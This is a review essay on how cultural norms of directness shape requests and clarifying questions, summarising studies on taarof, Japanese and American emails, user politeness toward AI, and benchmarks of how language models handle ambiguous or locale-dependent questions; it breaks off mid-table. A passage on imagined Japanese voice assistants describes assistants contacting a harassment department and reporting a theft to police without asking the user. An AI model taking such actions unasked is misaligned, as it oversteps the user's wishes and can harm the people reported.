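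The same person can also be direct in one setting and indirect in another. Holliday, in *‘High-context’ small cultures everywhere*, asks readers to imagine a newcomer at a British university tutorial. Everyone seems informal and may use first names, but there are unspoken rules about what students can say, and the tutor is quietly assessing them. Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found in 2003 that differences in indirectness between Americans and East Asians were larger at work than outside it. A ranking based on business meetings could therefore exaggerate how much the same people differ outside work.

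### Emails to the boss in Japan and the United States

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly in one setting. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers to write three emails in their own language to an imaginary boss they had known for years. The scenarios were asking for a favour, disagreeing and refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was in a high-context style for one email and a low-context style for the other.

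The researchers translated the Japanese emails into English and counted signs of a high-context style, such as hedges, apologies and polite requests. In the unaided emails, Japanese participants used significantly more of these signs than Americans did. Apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely" seemed to account for most of the difference.

The drafts then changed how both groups wrote. The table shows the average change from a participant's unaided email, in markers per 100 words.

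| Writers | With the low-context draft | With the high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Changes were much larger when the draft's style clashed with the writer's own culture. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but the larger changes may simply reflect how little participants edited the drafts. On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Anyone who sends a draft almost unchanged ends up with its style, so those who started furthest from that style change the most. In the study's statistical model, each additional marker in a participant's unaided email lowered their change score by 0.93, so very little of their original style survived.

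Some features of the experiment probably made the effect look larger than it would be in an office. The researchers chose drafts that contrasted as strongly as possible, and nobody sent the emails. They also analysed only people who had generated both drafts, which excluded 36 per cent of the Americans but only 3 per cent of the Japanese. Some of the excluded Americans said they wanted to write in their own words.

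The researchers chose the drafts from 54 they had generated with three AI models. Of the 54, those written from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.75 for those from English prompts. The choice of model mattered about as much, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaging 7.33 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 10.27. Colleagues who use different assistants could therefore drift towards different styles.

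The study's main limitation for clarifying questions is that its markers mostly measure how much people soften what they say, while Hall was concerned with how much they leave out. The high-context draft that asks for leave apologises repeatedly, but it also gives the days, the reason and the plan for covering the work, so a boss would have no more need to ask questions about it than about the blunter version. The findings are therefore more useful for deciding how an assistant should phrase a question in Japanese than whether it should ask one.

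### Taarof

The Persian custom of *taarof* is hard to place on any scale of directness, because people may say the opposite of what they want and expect others to know it. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver in Iran who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank the driver and leave, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

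Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts only the third offer. But refusing first is not always polite. A chief executive who declines a traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone at a meeting may seem disrespectful. If a host has already offered chocolate several times and says, "I won't take no for an answer," the guest should take a piece even without meaning to eat it.

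#### Why "Do you mean it?" does not help

Americans make offers of this kind too. *Ostensible Invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) compares 84 examples, mostly from students, with 72 sincere invitations. In one of the 84, Ross phones Cathy to cancel their plans to study together because he is going out with male friends in another city. He describes the evening and asks, "Do you want to come?" She says she'll pass. Both later confirmed that he had not expected her to accept and that she had known this.

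Isaacs and Clark call this an *ostensible invitation*. It differs from a lie because both people recognise the pretence and keep it up. Ross could show that he still liked Cathy's company without asking whether she was hurt. If she had asked, "Do you really mean it?", he could not have honestly answered yes or no, because he didn't really want her there that night but would have in other circumstances.

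Similarly, a passenger who asks the taxi driver "Do you mean it?" casts doubt on the courtesy and will probably hear "Of course" whether or not the offer was real. The passenger would learn nothing from that answer, as with any yes that people say out of politeness.

Refusing the driver's offer works better, because a driver who did not mean it can take the money without embarrassment, and one who did can repeat it. Isaacs and Clark list a lack of insistence among the signs that an invitation is not serious. CARLA, a language-research centre at the University of Minnesota, includes the same sign in its teaching materials, which draw partly on a study of Persian and English.

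In taarof, however, people also insist on offers they do not mean, so a single repetition is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all offers are sincere. After a refusal, people repeat a sincere offer 90 per cent of the time and an insincere one 50 per cent of the time. After *n* repetitions, the probability that the offer is sincere is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ).

This gives 0.64 after one repetition, 0.76 after two and 0.85 after three. If people repeated insincere offers only 10 per cent of the time, one repetition would give 0.9. The numbers are invented, and someone who has insisted once is probably more likely to insist again, which would make later repetitions less informative. But they show why a second or third round can be a sensible way to find out what someone means, even if it looks like empty ceremony to an outsider.

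Some direct questions are part of the ritual. In one of Gohari Sadr and colleagues' scenarios, a friend agrees to lend money for a down payment on a house. The polite reply is to ask whether the friend is sure and whether it would be too much trouble. The borrower should not ask how much, at least not yet. Asking whether the friend is sure is close to asking "Do you mean it?", but here it expresses reluctance to impose and gives the friend a chance to withdraw, without suggesting that the friend was pretending.

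#### TaarofBench

Gohari Sadr and colleagues turned such situations into TaarofBench, a test with 450 role-play scenarios. In about 70 per cent of them, etiquette calls for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. The model being tested plays one of the people and gives a single reply. Another model, GPT-4, judges whether the reply fits the behaviour the researchers drew from published accounts of taarof. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies.

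The researchers tested five models and also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were not Iranian, and a third were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their families while living abroad.

| Who replied | Appropriate replies where etiquette calls for taarof | Appropriate replies where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
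| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where etiquette called for taarof, no model scored above 42 per cent, about the same as the non-Iranians. The models were seldom rude. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of replies from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of all its replies were appropriate. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama 3 accepted with thanks and asked what there was.

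The English scenarios stated that the conversation took place in Iran. When the researchers removed that detail, the scores of the three larger models hardly changed. Translating the scenarios into Persian made far more difference. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. An Iranian who wrote to these models in English would therefore have missed most of this improvement.

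Llama 3 also improved when the researchers put 12 examples in the prompt, from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent on a held-out set of scenarios that called for taarof. Training it on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies raised the score to 79.5 per cent. Its score on scenarios where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

TaarofBench had each model reply only once, so it does not test whether models can learn from a second round of insistence, where much of the clarifying happens. Its scenarios also involve people talking to each other rather than to an assistant. An Iranian user may want help with a courteous reply to a host but not want to go through three rounds of courtesy with the assistant.

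#### Newer models

The five models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses the TaarofBench result as its main example of models that are polite in the wrong way.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven small models on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. Most accepted descriptions of both proper behaviour, such as standing up when elders arrive, and violations, such as staying seated for comfort. Extra training on Persian text did not fix this and may have made it worse. Llama 3.1 correctly rejected 73 per cent of violations, while Dorna 2, a version adapted to Persian, rejected only 30 per cent.

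The results for stronger models are better, though they come from other languages. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, published a test with 943 multiple-choice questions each in English and Mandarin. The test taker has to work out what someone really means, for example that a person who says the kitchen is a bit warm wants somebody to open a window. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 93.5 per cent in English and 92.9 per cent in Mandarin. On longer dialogues from television comedies, it outscored native speakers in five of the six comparisons.

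Cao and colleagues tested how well eight models understood hints in English and Mandarin, and found no significant overall difference between the languages. If Mandarin were simply more indirect, the models might be expected to do worse in it. The four from Chinese developers averaged 67.4 per cent in English and 70.7 per cent in Mandarin. The other four, Gemini and three Llama models, averaged 66.1 per cent in English and 56.3 per cent in Mandarin, with nearly all of the drop due to the Llama models. Performance seemed to depend more on the model than on the language. But most of the Mandarin questions were adapted from English ones, so they may omit kinds of indirectness that are distinctively Chinese.

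When the models made mistakes, they tended to take people literally. In the Mandarin dialogues that tested irony, 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15 per cent of the native speakers' errors. The human figure is based on only about 20 errors, but the models also tended towards literal readings in the other dialogue comparisons. Accepting the taxi driver's offer of a free ride is the same kind of mistake.

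### What a country label can predict

Knowing someone's country can completely settle some gaps in a request. If a person in Kenya asks for the emergency number, an assistant does not need to ask which country's number they want. The person's country is much less useful for predicting how they will react to a clarifying question.

Countries can differ clearly on average in a specific behaviour within a specific relationship. Japanese workers soften an email to their boss more than American workers do, and Iranians are more likely than non-Iranians to know when to refuse a first offer. A designer could reasonably use such findings to set a default tone in Japanese, or to suggest a polite refusal to someone answering an Iranian host. The findings do not show how much a requester has left out, or whether that person would mind being asked about it.

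Even for taarof, nationality is an imprecise guide. Native speakers departed from the expected reply in almost one case in five, and heritage speakers scored about midway between native speakers and non-Iranians. Many native and heritage speakers would call themselves Iranian. A person's latest message, the language they wrote it in, and how they answered the last question will often be better evidence than their nationality, and an assistant can use all three without asking for more.

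Relying on the label can also do harm. An assistant that took every Iranian's "No, thank you" as a ritual first refusal would offer again, and would sometimes pester someone who meant no.

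## What users in different countries expect an assistant to ask

Most of the evidence about rank and face comes from conversations between people. Some of these customs may not apply to an assistant, because it has no seniority, takes no offence and cannot lose face by asking a question. But the person making the request may still mind being asked.

### Do people treat an assistant like a person?

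In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues found in experiments that people applied social habits to computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that participants returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured computers on their own team. They did this even while denying that computers deserved social treatment, which suggests that the habits were automatic. If habits about questions are automatic too, a user in Hanoi might find it abrupt when an assistant says "Huh?", as a senior would if a junior said it. But the experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, and people may respond differently to an assistant they use every day.

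The main evidence against people carrying their conversational habits over to AI is that they are often blunt with it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations. The tone was "blunt" in 81.5 per cent, meaning that users made requests without softening them and did not acknowledge the replies. It was polite in 5.6 per cent and rude in 0.9 per cent. These figures do not show how the same people write to colleagues.

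Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, more directly compared customers' messages to human agents with their messages to chatbots. They had a language model rate each message from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and 5.3 per cent higher for grammar, but did not differ significantly in how informative or explicit they were. So customers changed their tone with chatbots without leaving more out, and a chatbot would have had about as much reason as a human agent to ask for clarification.

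Studies disagree on whether users become more or less polite to an AI during a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users seldom say "please" in their first message and say it more often later, perhaps because they begin to treat the AI as a conversation partner. People who keep talking may also be more polite than those who leave after one answer. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a study in which politeness towards AI declined during the interaction, and faster than it did between humans. Politeness may also depend on the kind of system. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) mentions research in which people were more likely to call themselves polite towards more advanced AI.

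Users' bluntness towards an assistant is weak evidence of how they would react to its clarifying questions. People soften a request to protect the recipient's face, and they may reasonably decide that software has no face to protect. They could still dislike it when the software questions them, just as a manager who gives curt orders may be quick to notice disrespect from juniors.

### When an assistant keeps misunderstanding

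In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) studied how misunderstandings affect users. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh with multilingual or multicultural backgrounds who had all had bad experiences with a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri. Participants described a frustrating experience and drew the assistant as a person. One drew red sparks bursting out of it to represent the harm it had done her.

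The researchers identified six kinds of harm that follow when an assistant works poorly for someone. They suggest that after an error the assistant should direct blame away from the user, show cultural sensitivity and occasionally affirm the user's identity. An assistant can direct blame away from the user through the way it asks for clarification. For example, "I didn't catch the name" blames the software, while "Please say the name more clearly" blames the speaker.

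Wording questions better doesn't reduce how many an assistant asks. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research showing that speech recognition makes more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans, and for people with "non-standard" accents even when they are fluent. Suppose an assistant mishears one request in 20 from one person and one in 5 from another. If it asks after every error, it will question the second person four times as often, even though it applies the same rule to both.

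The study supports the idea that people can feel hurt by a machine that takes no offence itself. It does not show how common this is, because the researchers chose people who had had bad experiences and used no comparison group. Most of the trouble also came from assistants misrecognising speech, so the findings apply less directly to unclear typed requests.

### Imagined assistants in the United States and Japan

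Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe (2024), in *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity*, asked 64 Americans and 71 people in Japan to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant. The Americans wrote in English and the participants in Japan wrote in Japanese. Each received three situations: talking about the weekend's weather, discussing some interesting news, and seeking advice about a difficult situation with a friend or co-worker.

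The researchers collected 282 usable dialogues in November 2021 and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so participants were probably thinking of assistants like Siri and Alexa.

| What the imagined assistant does | American dialogues | Japanese dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question when the user wants advice | 11 of 32 (34%) | 9 of 59 (15%) |
| Asks a question about the weather | 5 of 35 (14%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |
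| Anticipates a need, in any situation | 5 (about 5%) | 26 (about 15%) |

For the advice scenario, the paper gives "11 of 21" and "9 of 50", but its test statistic fits only if 21 and 50 count the dialogues without a question, not all dialogues. The weather figures have the same problem. The table omits the comparison for news because the news figures add up to 127 dialogues, and only about 93 exist.

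Many of the assistant's questions may not have been clarifying questions. In one American dialogue, the user says they heard great news and the assistant asks what it was. In another, the user mentions a bad conversation and the assistant asks what happened. These questions invite the user to continue a story, and someone who welcomes them could still find a clarifying question like "Which Friday?" annoying.

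#### Consideration and "reading the air"

Seaborn and colleagues link the anticipation in the Japanese dialogues to *omoiyari*, or consideration for others. It involves *kūki wo yomu*, "reading the air", which means working out what someone needs from the situation instead of asking or waiting to be asked. The idea resembles Hall's high-context communication. In one Japanese dialogue, the user says their child has a sports day at the weekend and they hope it will be sunny. The assistant gives the forecast without being asked.

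Under the ask-or-guess rule, reading the air is a guess. An unwanted forecast does almost no harm. But another Japanese participant imagined telling the assistant that they did not want to go to work because of harassment. In this scenario, the assistant sympathises and says it will talk to the department that handles harassment. If the user only wanted sympathy, contacting the department could be a serious mistake.

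In a third dialogue, the user blames a theft on Korean residents of Japan, and the assistant immediately reports the theft to the police. Seaborn and colleagues suggest that the assistant could instead have asked how the user knew who was responsible, what was missing and when it had disappeared. Although they recommend that assistants read the air in Japan, they still want assistants to ask questions in some cases.

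An assistant can also anticipate a need by asking about it. One American imagined mentioning the cold weather and hearing the assistant reply, "Do you have warm clothes?"

Participants in both countries left a lot unsaid. Most of those who asked about the weather did not say where they were. One Japanese participant asked about the sentence in "that" criminal case without specifying which, and another asked about colleagues' relationships and personalities. An ideal assistant would already have this information and so have no reason to ask, but the study does not show whether Japanese users would prefer a question or a guess from a real assistant, which often lacks it.

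#### Culture or familiarity?

Seaborn and colleagues consider another explanation, that the Americans were more used to voice assistants. Some American dialogues began with a phrase to wake the assistant, such as "Hey Aimee", but no Japanese ones did. In 17 American dialogues and 8 Japanese ones, the assistant acknowledged or repeated what the user had said. The researchers suggest that Americans had learned to expect this from assistants that often misunderstood them. The same experience could have led them to imagine more questions.

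Familiarity seems less able to explain the difference in anticipation. Japanese participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about using technology and attitudes to it tended to write more anticipation into their dialogues (a correlation of 0.46). This is the opposite of what would be expected if inexperience led people to imagine an assistant that almost reads minds. Americans scored higher on average than the Japanese participants but wrote less anticipation. The questionnaire covered technology in general, though, so it is an imperfect measure of experience with voice assistants.

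Some of the differences could have simpler causes. Many Japanese participants wrote only one line, such as "Ukraine issue", which gave the assistant no chance to ask anything. The Japanese group was also older, with 30 of 71 participants aged 55 or over, compared with 7 of 64 Americans. Each difference in the table had roughly a 3 or 4 per cent probability of arising by chance. Because the researchers compared more than 20 features of the dialogues, a few such results would not be surprising even if the two countries did not differ.

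Japanese participants did not always expect the assistant to infer more than American participants did. In 57 American and 62 Japanese dialogues, the assistant recognised without an explicit cue that it was its turn to act or respond. This was a larger share of the American dialogues, since Japanese participants wrote nearly two-thirds of all the dialogues.

Grammar may be the clearest sign of human customs in the Japanese dialogues. In 92 of them, the user wrote in *tameguchi*, the plain style people use with friends and family, and the assistant usually replied formally. A senior might speak to a junior this way, so some users may be treating the assistant as a junior. But the plain style is also shorter, so people may use it with a machine just to save effort.

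### What people want from AI in general

Surveys about AI in general give conflicting hints about whether users want clarifying questions. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more willing to accept AI with autonomy, spontaneity and emotions.

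People who want control may prefer an assistant to ask before it acts, while people comfortable with an autonomous assistant may be happy for it to guess. European Americans would then want more questions than Chinese people. But people who want a connection with AI may enjoy its questions, in which case Chinese people would want more. The survey did not test which of these is true. It found that African Americans resembled both other groups, so even a reliable difference between China and the United States would not describe everyone in the United States.

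*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million posts on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. Chinese users tended to discuss conversational agents as a source of enjoyment and were generally positive about them. American users discussed them more as tools and had mixed feelings. Someone who chats for pleasure has less reason to resent an extra question than someone trying to finish a task. Whether people mind extra questions may therefore depend more on what they use an assistant for than on where they live. A Chinese user booking a train may be in as much of a hurry as an American one.

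### Experiments in more than one country

The most direct test would be to give people in several countries the same assistant and randomly vary whether it asks clarifying questions. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, but everyone in the study spoke English as their first language. Those who answered questions gave an average of 2.8 out of 7 when asked whether this took extra effort, and they rated the questions' usefulness at almost 8 out of 10. Answering was evidently not much of a burden for them, but the researchers had chosen the questions carefully, and participants only had to pick one of two options.

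*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a comparison across countries. In the study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's humanlike design, which included a name, emojis, informal language and varying response speeds, independently of its sociability, which included warmth, empathy and social follow-up questions.

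The effects seemed to differ by country. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more inclined to use AI again and to trust it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but no added sociability made people less inclined to do either. That version lacked the extra follow-up questions, so the result is not evidence that Japanese users dislike them. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They also changed warmth, empathy and questions together, so the results do not isolate the effect of the questions.

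*AI chatbots in mental Health* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 394 people in the United States with 401 in China. Petrova (2026) explains in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* that participants read a conversation between a person and ChatGPT about mental health. Some conversations had a single question and answer, and others had several turns. Americans rated the longer conversations higher on every measure, while length made no difference to Chinese ratings. Chinese ratings were often already at the top of the scale, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are more willing to spend time on a conversation. Also, the person in the transcript asked the follow-up questions, not the chatbot.

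#### Judging replies in Chinese and Japanese

In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) used two languages to test a system that asks clarifying questions. PragAlign helps people reply to messages from, for example, a professor or a colleague. It first sorts details of the situation into observed, inferred and unknown. If an unknown detail could change the reply, it asks the user one question. Otherwise, it drafts the reply without asking.

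Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers ranked three replies for each of ten situations, using versions in their own language. One reply came from PragAlign. A language model wrote the other two, one directly from the message and the user's request and one after a general reminder to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. The table shows the average rank, from 1 (most appropriate) to 3 (least appropriate).

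| How the model wrote the reply | Chinese judges | Japanese judges |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| With a general reminder | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| With PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |

The Chinese judges clearly preferred PragAlign's replies. The Japanese judges ranked them first in 40 per cent of cases, more often than either alternative, but last in 37 per cent, and the overall differences were not significant. With only three judges, the study could easily have missed a real preference. The two groups agreed on the best reply in five of the ten situations, and four of those five replies were PragAlign's. They tended to agree on how a reply should handle facts and commitments, but to differ on how brief it should be and how much it should explain.

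Even the Chinese result does not measure how welcome the questions were. PragAlign did not always ask a question, and its sorting of known and unknown details may have improved the replies by itself. The judges also saw only finished replies, so none of them had to answer a question.

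## What language models do with unclear requests in different languages

Users' attitudes toward clarifying questions matter only if the assistant asks them, and in most tests, language models guess what the user meant instead. Researchers have compared those guesses in a dozen languages, but nearly all the research on when models ask has used English requests.

### Which country a model assumes

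Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models on LocQA, a set of 44 questions in 12 languages about emergency numbers, tax years and similar facts. The models received no instructions, and the language was the only clue to the user's country. Annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language, so Switzerland counts once for French and once for German.

One aim was to measure how often models give the American answer to someone who is not writing in English. A simple count would be misleading, because the American answer is sometimes right elsewhere too. A model that gives the drinking age as 21 in Indonesian may be correct, since that is also the age in Indonesia. The researchers therefore subtract the matches that they would expect anyway:

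US bias = observed share − expected share.

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the response includes the American answer. The expected share is the proportion of the language's locales where the American answer is correct, averaged over the questions.

Suppose a test has four questions in Indonesian, a language whose locales in LocQA are Indonesia and Malaysia. The American answer is right in both countries for the first question, in one of them for the second, and in neither for the other two. The expected share is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. If a model includes the American answer in three of its four responses, the observed share is 0.75 and the bias is 0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375.

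Across all models and the 11 non-English languages, 50 per cent of responses included American answers, compared with an expected 26 per cent. This bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

These averages combine different kinds of response. In 6.5 per cent of cases, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the United States constitution. In another 8.7 per cent, the model gave an answer that was right in the United States and in some, but not all, of the places where people speak the language. Someone who asks in Spanish for the emergency number and gets 911 can use it in Mexico, but the number in Spain is 112.

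The largest group, 17.5 per cent, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. When asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, a model replied that it depended on the location and listed the codes for Korea, North America and Japan. Most Korean speakers don't need the extra codes, but they can easily pick out their own.

The bias score penalises this kind of list as much as a wrong answer. It can even penalise a complete answer in Spanish, because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish locales. A correct list of emergency numbers for all 20 countries would include 911, so the observed share for that question would be 1, well above the expected share. The 6.5 per cent is therefore a better guide to how often an American default leaves someone without a usable answer, though some people who got an answer like 911 would also belong in that group.

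#### Training and population

Developers first train a *base* model to continue text and then *instruction-tune* it to respond helpfully to requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models. The tuned versions had more US bias in every model family. They also listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most tended to gain the most US bias (a correlation of 0.95). A likely explanation is that tuning teaches models to offer several options, usually including the United States.

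Models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. In French, they gave answers for France too often and answers for Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo too rarely. In Spanish, they too rarely gave answers for countries such as Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua.

"Too often" here means more often than if every country received equal attention. But an assistant that has to guess will be right more often if it favours the countries where most of its users live. The models favoured large countries less than this reasoning would suggest. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher, on a scale where 1 means its fair share among countries. Guessing by population also means that the errors always fall on the same people, so a user in Haiti may get the French answer every time.

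Even when the researchers named the country, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", some models gave the American answer. Among models that were right more than 70 per cent of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes.

#### Replies with no answer

LocQA does not show how often models asked which country the user meant. In 18.2 per cent of responses, the automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found neither the American answer nor a correct answer for any of the language's locales. This group would include replies that only asked "Which country are you in?", along with refusals, vague remarks and wrong answers that matched no country. Mor-Lan and colleagues did not count how many were questions, so we know only that at most 18.2 per cent of responses consisted of a question alone. The share that contained a question could be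 higher, because a reply that gave the Korean code and then asked where the user lived would fall outside this group.

The proportion with no matching answer ranged from 11.3 per cent in English to 27.8 per cent in Hebrew. This may be because LocQA has seven locales for English and one for Hebrew, so a mistaken answer in English has more chances to match the correct answer for some country. Models could also be more cautious in Hebrew.

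### Recognising a country but using the wrong units

An assistant often has evidence of a user's country besides the language of a single question. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use such evidence. Its dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 short conversations in English about pictures. In one, a customer gives a support agent a name and phone number, then asks for the reading on a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A customer called Antoine with a French phone number should get the answer in Celsius, and one called James with an American number should get it in Fahrenheit. The conversations are otherwise identical.

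The researchers tested separately whether models could identify the user's country and whether they chose that country's units. With one clue, such as the user's name, models identified the country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When the user said outright "I am from France", the gap narrowed for most models but did not disappear.

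The models did better when they could reason before answering. They improved most when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first, and the best model in each family then chose units about as well as it identified countries. Smaller models still did worse. The models evidently had information about both the user's country and the units used there, but often did not combine the two.

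A clarifying question would have been little use here, because the conversation already contained the answer. Antoine had just given the assistant a French phone number, and he might reasonably be annoyed if it then asked where he lived.

The test did not allow such a question anyway, because the prompt required one number and one unit even if the model was unsure. This also ruled out "40 °C (104 °F)", which would suit both Antoine and James. To check the clues, Miao and colleagues had people take the chatbot's role. After the researchers removed participants who misunderstood the task, the rest chose the expected units 91 per cent of the time.

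When a question came with no earlier conversation, models did not consistently assume that the user was American. When they named a country, it was most often the United States, but they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use. Prices were an exception, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars and other models did much the same. So a model's default may depend on the subject of the question as well as its language.

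Clues can also change an answer without making it more suitable. The researchers showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked whether the time was, for example, evening or night. When they added one clue about the user's country, an answer changed from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. A model adapting to local usage would probably not have changed its answer in the same way for nearly every country.

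In a small additional test for CAPRI, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to one model, Qwen3-VL-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Although the language made the country easy to guess, the model gave the price in US dollars 29 per cent of the time when it saw only the final question, and 5 per cent when it saw the whole conversation. The researchers counted France as the right country for French and Brazil for Portuguese, which would be wrong for a user in Haiti or Portugal.

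### Recognising ambiguity without asking

CAPRI's prompt forced the models to guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) let ten models ask and found that they seldom did. The study used 1,000 English questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Of the 1,000, 575 had more than one reasonable interpretation and 425 had only one. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the programme started on different dates in the United States and Britain.

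The researchers had the models answer the questions and used another model to check whether each response contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, they asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
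|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

No model asked about more than 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not act on it. The table clearly shows that they do not act on it, but the evidence that they recognise it is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1 called three-quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged it necessary, they would have bothered many users whose questions were clear.

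The models asked few clarifying questions, and not always because a request was ambiguous. Claude Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often when the user's question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

#### The effect of search results

Many assistants look up information before they answer. To imitate this, Su and Cardie repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models gave more correct answers, but eight of the ten asked even fewer questions about ambiguous requests. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3 to 0.3. Several of the other models asked only three or four fewer questions.

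Passages about one interpretation may hide the others by making a question look answerable. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly whether questions were ambiguous, it identified 80.3 per cent of the ambiguous ones without the passages but only 62.4 per cent with them.

#### How much the figures show

Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible, because it rewards responses that people rate as helpful, and people may prefer getting an answer to being asked a question. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted for an answer. Guessing at a trivia question is also usually harmless, so a low rate of asking might be sensible under the ask-or-guess rule.

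The exact percentages are also uncertain because the checking model's labels were inconsistent. It labelled 99.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3 per cent as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. At least 99.2 per cent should therefore have been classified as only an answer, but the checking model put just 91.7 per cent in that category. Even if all the other responses contained a clarifying question, they would make up less than 9 per cent of the total.

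All ten models are now old, and newer ones may ask more often. Su and Cardie call the two Claude models version 3.5 in most of the paper, but one table lists them as version 4.5.

### When the prompt offers a choice

The same model can behave very differently when its instructions mention clarifying questions. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to choose between answering and asking. GPT-4.1 sought clarification on 77.7 per cent of the unclear opening requests here, compared with 0.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. The two tests used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the instruction matters a great deal.

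ClarifyMT-Bench has 1,020 unclear requests, such as "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" Each continues in six ways, depending on how an imaginary user replies to the first clarifying question. Language models wrote most of the material and people checked it. The published examples are all in English. The table gives examples of the replies and shows how often, on average, the ten models then made the right choice.

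| User's reply | Right choice | Average correct | Range |
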